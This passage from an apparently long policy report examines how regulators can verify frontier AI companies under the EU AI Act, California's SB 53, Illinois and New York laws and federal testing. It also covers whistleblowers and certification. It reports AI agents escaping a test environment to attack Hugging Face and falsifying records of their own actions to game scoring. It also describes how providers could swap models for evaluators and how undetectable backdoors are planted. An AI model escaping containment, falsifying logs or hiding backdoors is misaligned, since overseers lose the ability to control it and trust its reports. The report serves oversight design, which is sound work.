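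The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. A provider that expects to fail an evaluation might rather pay the fine than give access, so the power to withdraw the model may matter more.

### Whether the evaluators have the right model

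Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires a provider to prove that the model it supplies for evaluation is the one its customers use. Switching off the logs would hide the evaluators' questions from the company, but the company would still know which connection belonged to the Commission and could connect the Commission to a more cautious version of the model. It would also remove the record that could reveal someone using an evaluator's stolen password.

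The evaluators could use their access to the hosting computers to hash the weights on a random sample of the machines serving customers and compare each hash with that of the model they tested. They would need to run their own software or use hardware attestation, because the provider's software could report a false hash. They would also have to compare the hidden instructions and filters with those used in the test.

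The AI Office could run a cheaper check by buying answers under a cover identity and applying the identity tests described earlier. If the company uses a model only internally, the evaluators would have to rely on the company's computers and records.

The AI Office could also send a formal request under Article 91 asking which exact version each product uses. If the provider then supplied a different model for the evaluation, its written answer would be evidence against it. The Commission normally has five years from an offence to impose a fine, and can reopen a case that was closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Those rules will help only if someone discovers the deception, perhaps through the whistleblower tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

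### Data sets and source code of high-risk systems

National authorities have different powers over high-risk systems. Article 74(12) requires a provider to give them full access to its documentation and to the system's training, validation and testing data sets when they need this for their work. They may get the data remotely, for example through an API.

Under Article 74(13), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, authorities can see source code only if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. Seeing the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements. The authorities must also have exhausted the tests and checks they can perform with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

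Suppose an authority is examining hiring software that seems to reject qualified women. It could check the training data for past discrimination and test the software with matched applications. If neither explained the rejections, it could demand the source code.

Neither the data sets nor the code would prove which system employers use. A provider could hand over a clean data set and train the commercial version on another. The source code of a modern AI system also shows little about its behaviour without the weights, which Article 74(13) does not mention. To find out which system employers use, the authority may learn more from the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. Article 21 entitles it to those logs if the provider controls them, and it could compare them with the experiences of real applicants.

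Article 78 requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion could make it harder for another authority to recheck a finding.

These powers will matter little until the duties they enforce take effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline to tell the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had done so, according to 高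 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Evaluators chosen by the providers will probably do most of the outside testing of general-purpose models in the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show that they comply by other means. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, although Meta declined when the code came out.

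A provider that signs agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model with systemic risk, as well as testing it itself. There are two exceptions:

- **A similarly safe model.** The provider can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is no riskier than one that has already met the code's conditions for a safe reference model.
- **No suitable evaluator.** The provider can go ahead if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

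The exception for similar models saves money on minor updates, but it relies on the provider's own comparison. If the provider has missed a new danger, it may also wrongly conclude that it doesn't need an outside evaluator. The other exception reflects a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a provider less reason to offer terms that good evaluators would accept.

The code also asks providers to give outside evaluators adequate access after release, including to a version with few safeguards. This access can reveal a model's capabilities, but the provider still selects the evaluators and supplies the version they test.

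The AI Office wants to make it harder to choose a weak or friendly evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes the office's plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. The topics include what these evaluators should see, what they may publish, on what grounds a company may redact their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. The answers could give the AI Office a standard for judging arrangements like OpenAI's.

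### The first requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to PPC Land. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another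 and then impose a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents that it considered insufficient. Euronews asked whether the act covers models that escape during testing in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

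The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the AI Office could examine a model on the market but might be unable to demand the records of a test in which an unreleased model attacked another company. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's test may not count as that because the company meant it to stay isolated.

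But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run, so the duty to manage systemic risk may start well before release. A provider's failure to contain its agents during a test is also relevant to whether it can control the models it already sells. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A court may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

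The AI Office also has few people to carry out evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than the FAA had in the office overseeing Boeing's certification staff, and the unit has to cover a whole industry. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the AI Office needs enough specialists of its own to choose them and judge their work.

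### Objections about cost and secrecy

Companies object that the rules are expensive. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, cites a survey commissioned by ACT | The App Association, a trade group. The survey estimated that delays to AI launches caused by regulation cost the average technology start-up in the EU and Britain between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. Even if the estimate is right, it is of little use for judging the cost of an AI Office evaluation. Few start-ups train models with systemic risk, and those that do can usually afford far more. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, welcomed the legal certainty the draft offered.

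The objection about secrecy is stronger. Article 78 forbids officials to disclose the weights, and the Commission must check the security of the experts it appoints, but neither rule can undo a leak. The implementing regulation permits evaluators to examine the weights on the provider's machines, which can reduce the risk.

Another reply is to use sealed hardware. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure environment. Mills reports that the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions. But the model was small, and the test ran on Google's own cloud service. The two sides also agreed in advance on what could be released, which a regulator would need to decide for itself.

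### What the Digital Services Act shows about enforcing access

The EU has already tried to enforce a right of access against social media companies. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers study their public data. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act, compared with 3% under the AI Act for general-purpose models.

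In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under that law. The decision covered X's misleading blue checkmarks, its inadequate advertising database and researchers' access to data. X's terms forbade eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and its process for granting official access was unnecessarily difficult. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the database and the access problems.

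In October 2025, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures and tools for requesting public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The findings were not final, and the companies could contest them or offer changes. But the findings show that the Commission does not consider handing over some data enough to comply.

Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request data that platforms do not publish. In December, TikTok made binding commitments to show ads in its advertising database as users saw them and to add new ones within 24 hours. Such requirements would make it easier to compare a database with what users see, but would not prevent a clean-up like Meta's in Japan.

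The case against X took almost two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine. At that pace, an AI company could replace the model under investigation several times before the Commission reached a decision. The AI Act's emergency measures could be faster, but the Commission would first need evidence of a breach. Researchers could tell that X was withholding data because the posts were visible on its website, but the AI Office may not know what a company is withholding about an unreleased model until it has access inside the company.

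## United States: disclosure laws in the states and government testing before release

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and to the computers that run it. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws gives officials that power. They mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government tests some leading models before release, under formally voluntary arrangements that the public learns little about.

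### What California can learn under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

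- publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally, normally every three months;
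- tell that office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A company could therefore comply by stating that it rarely uses outside assessors.

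SB 53 turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties by penalising it for breaking its own framework. But the company can withdraw a promise without penalty by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances.

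The law does not require audits or let officials inspect a company. The state can open a customer account to check whether a public model behaves as its report describes, but it has no comparable way to check a summary about internal use. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction where they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit.

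SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This defence is fair to a developer that made an honest mistake, but the state would need internal records to show that a developer knew its statement was false or misleading.

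### Whistleblowers

Without inspections, the state depends heavily on insiders to report problems. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If the employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

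But an employee is covered only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training computers might be the first to notice agents misbehaving and still not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. One change removed contractors. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are not Anthropic's employees, so the new protection probably does not cover them either.

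### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who based *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on the principle "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that regulating early may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies verify the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

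Requiring disclosure is a reasonable way to start regulating a technology that officials do not yet understand well, but SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify anything. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to meet opponents' concerns.

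The lack of checks is a particular problem for a law meant to produce evidence, because if a company underestimates a risk and nobody notices, legislators may repeat the mistake in the next law. Singer and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation, making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that does AI research without people. Two contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works at the California office that receives the companies' disclosures.

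### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face produced the kind of evidence SB 53 was meant to collect, but OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. The law counts four events as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
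3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth event could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the law "arguably" did not apply. They mainly doubt that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, because it did limited harm.

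KQED reported without qualification that OpenAI had no duty to report, partly because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious reading fits the law's text better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, before METR and Redwood found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. That finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, although the false entries seemed aimed at the test's scoring rather than OpenAI's monitoring.

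Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law and had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. An earlier version covered more incidents, but legislators narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm. A company can now decide in good faith that an unclear case falls outside the definition, and the state may never learn that the question arose.

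California would have learned very little from a report anyway. The report has to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to file. It voluntarily published a fuller account on 21 July. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

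They recommend letting agencies decide what reports must contain and investigate afterwards. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice at first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency. They also want states to share more of what they learn. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but the list of reports they may share omits the summaries about internal use. Signs of a problem like OpenAI's might first appear in those summaries, and federal experts may be better able to interpret them.

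### Illinois' yearly audit and New York's new office

Illinois copied much of California's law and added the audit that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

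| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

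Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of leading models. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

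The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Charnock and colleagues consider safeguards of this kind sufficient to contain most dangers of access.

The right to materials is broader than anything New York City's hiring law gives its auditors, but the act does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff, and a company could argue that neither counts as "materials". The act also does not require the auditor to confirm that the records are complete, for example by comparing monitoring logs with an independent list of the agents that ran.

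The audit also measures the company against a standard that the company wrote. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made demanding promises. The auditor has to check compliance only with the part of the act on frameworks and disclosures. The duty to report incidents is in a separate part, so an auditor could approve a company without checking whether it had reported every incident.

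The state receives less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, though they did not specify how.

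An auditor that wants next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's payment is fixed. Illinois could have reduced this incentive by assigning auditors itself. But the act does require large developers to pay fees to cover the cost of administering it, and the state could use that money to hire people who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

Illinois also requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. But both states define an incident the same way, so the shorter deadline would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

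New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, relies on a specialised regulator instead of an audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office that can write rules inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that this office will enforce some of the duties and the attorney general will enforce others.

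The final version moved New York closer to California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The power to write rules may matter more. If it extends to the content of incident reports, New York could, without a new law, ask for the details that Arnold and Llerena want.

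### Federal testing before release

State officials first see a company's report on a model when the model is released, or shortly before, while federal testers may get the model itself earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests leading models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The work covered the models' capabilities and how well safeguards prevented biological misuse, and OpenAI says it led to concrete improvements to its systems.

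The agreements can give testers more access than an ordinary customer gets. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given the two institutes versions of its systems with different levels of protection, including some with none, and internal documents about its safeguards. To judge the product, testers also need the finished version that customers will use.

OpenAI thinks reports of outside evaluations should identify the system tested, its tools, the methods and computing resources used, and the checks on the results. Readers would then know what the testers examined, but not whether the company later released the same system. A developer may keep training a model or change its filters after the test, often for good reasons.

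After the release, CAISI could check this cheaply by comparing the answers from its official test with answers it buys through customer accounts. OpenAI's description of the testing does not mention such a check.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that companies now face licensing in practice.

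After Anthropic's experience, a company may doubt that it can safely refuse a voluntary test, which could give testers better access than their agreements alone would. But export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law because they can stop a company from offering a model without specifying what it must prove to offer it again. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore cannot judge whether the tests are demanding or whether the government treats competitors alike.

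Thirty days is also short, since even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe can take longer. And a test tied to release may never happen for a model that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The British institute began in 2023 as a research body rather than a regulator, and it also works through partnerships with companies. CAISI has more leverage because it belongs to the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The two can share expertise, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that American officials draw on the British institute's research. They also point out that Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. American officials might then receive information from European authorities that a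 Californian company did not have to disclose to California.

### Proposals for compulsory checks

In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, would also have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

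Amodei's plan would cover the period before release, when state laws require little and federal testing is voluntary. The waiting period would give evaluators two or three times as long as the executive order does, at the stage when a company first uses a new model internally. Its value would depend on details such as who chooses the evaluators and whether they can verify which models the company is running.

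Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large companies may gain from costly rules because they can afford lawyers and auditors that small competitors cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, rejects the same charge against two new California bills because their main restrictions apply only to the leading developers and would put them at a disadvantage.

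Who is right about cost depends largely on the threshold for such rules. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $5 million annual audit would take 1% of revenue, a real expense but unlikely to drive it out of business. The criticism is more convincing where companies influence the checks. Under Illinois' law, for example, a developer writes the standard, hires the auditor and redacts the report before the state sees it.

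California may soon go further. It has recently passed two other laws on auditing, but neither requires AI developers to be audited (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and a company can cite their audit in its defence if sued over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence.

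On 18 November California published recommendations for compulsory checks, summarised in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. Companies would have to report more incidents, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

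Legislators introduced bills along these lines on 7 December. AB 1 would revise SB 53 to place independent evaluators inside the companies, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also reports. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would also strengthen enforcement and lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and delay their use of new models for that research. SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

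Federal opposition could stop or delay any of these bills. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so AB 1's evaluators would probably not start work before 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to bring the bill into force sooner.

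## What a regulator can do when it cannot verify a claim

Even evaluators working inside an AI company, as California's AB 1 proposes, could not check every claim. The company may refuse access, the check may cost too much, the law may protect secret information, or no known test may settle the question. The right response depends on which obstacle the regulator faces.

A company's refusal to share information is a legal problem. METR and Redwood could not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, because their agreement excluded the subject. A regulator with a right to a company's records can fine the company for withholding them, as the EU can, or treat the refusal as a failed test.

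If checking everything costs too much, the regulator can check a few companies at random and rely on penalties to deter the rest. It can sometimes also save money by substituting one resource for another, such as asking more test questions so that it needs less access to the model's internals.

Secrecy is a harder problem because the company may have good reasons for it. A lender, for example, cannot freely hand over its customers' files. Even an API can expose private information, and Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used APIs to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities. Reading rooms, cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware can allow some checks without disclosure.

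If no test exists, more money, access or legal power will not help. Cryptographers have proved that this can happen with planted flaws.

### Flaws that an auditor with the weights cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a supplier to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve a loan when the application contains a tiny change, such as different final digits in the amount requested. The supplier could then charge applicants to learn which digits to use. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the trigger.

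A supplier can build such a backdoor with a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that reverses the decision if the application contains a hidden valid signature. An auditor who can only ask the model questions would have to forge a signature to find a trigger, but one who could read the model's code might notice the extra component.

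A second technique defeats even that auditor. Some training methods start by drawing random numbers. The supplier follows the agreed method on the agreed data, but draws numbers that contain a hidden pattern, which it can later use to work out how to alter any application. The auditor may see the weights, the training data and the random numbers, and still be unable to distinguish the model from one trained honestly.

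This proof assumes that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing time and that certain mathematical problems, some also used in cryptography, are as hard as experts believe. It covers only particular training methods and networks with one hidden layer, while leading language models have many. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to deep networks.

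These proofs show that someone could plant such a flaw, not that any AI company has. But they mean that a regulator can't rule out a backdoor just because an auditor with full access found none.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider several defences that do not require finding the flaw, but all have gaps. The supplier could prove that it trained the model correctly with random numbers provided by the customer. This works if the supplier provides only computing power, but an AI company usually chooses the training method too. The customer could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt the trigger only if the customer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and a supplier who knows the noise level can choose a bigger trigger.

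*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares a better defence to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Its simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. You want 20 + 30 but do not know whether the program gets that sum wrong. You pick a random number, such as 7, and ask the program for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two results. If all three answers are right, you get 50. Each attempt fails at most about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³), so repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

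The trick works because the simple structure of addition lets you replace one suspicious question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple rules, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree. Their methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the supplier's honesty. But nobody has a simple formula for whether a chatbot's reply is safe, so a regulator cannot yet use this defence on the models it worries about most.

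### Making executives swear to it

When a regulator cannot check a claim, it can make a named person responsible for its accuracy. After accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify its financial reports. Those who knowingly certify a false report face up to ten years in prison, or 20 if they do so wilfully. This gives executives a strong reason to question the staff who prepared the figures before signing.

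Convictions can still be difficult to win. In 2003, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth became the first chief executive charged under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy, who denied knowing about it.

The act also seems to have changed how companies improve their figures. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies made fewer misleading accounting adjustments after the act but more changes to their actual operations, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. A certificate does not prevent such changes, because the accounts remain accurate. The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, since the act brought in other reforms and the scandals had made everyone more careful.

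With AI, certification would work best for narrow facts. An executive could swear that the model with a particular hash answered the evaluators' questions and served every customer in March. The company's staff can find out whether that is true, and a leaked log could later prove it false. It would be much harder to prosecute an executive for swearing that "our model is safe". The regulator should write the statement itself, or companies may choose vague wording.

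### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

An employee may know that a certificate is false long before a regulator suspects it. Rewards seem to encourage such people to speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare and 14% in other industries. In healthcare, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

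The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. The same scheme would achieve little under California's SB 53, because the maximum penalty for a violation is exactly $1 million and so doesn't exceed the threshold. Even without the threshold, the largest reward for one violation would be $300,000. AI researchers can lose far more by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

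Legal protection for whistleblowers is also patchy. Many state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would cover anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to SB 53's much higher threshold of catastrophic risk. A later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill, would also protect contractors.

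In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

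OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were dismissed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct that violated its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".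 OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The law may not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks this is probably the right rule, though he withheld judgement on these dismissals. A good argument for the rule is that an employee free to pass secrets to any safety group could expose details that help an attacker. Nolan also reports that California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena the same week. The law might have protected the researchers if they had taken a serious safety concern to the attorney general instead of METR.

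But embedded evaluators work for private groups and depend on staff who speak freely. In a joint letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit auditors' access. OpenAI made a new agreement with METR in November, but its staff may still talk less openly if they do not know which conversations could get them fired. A company could reduce that risk by telling employees in writing what they may share with an authorised evaluator. Legislators could also protect anyone who answers such an evaluator's questions honestly.

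### Arriving without notice

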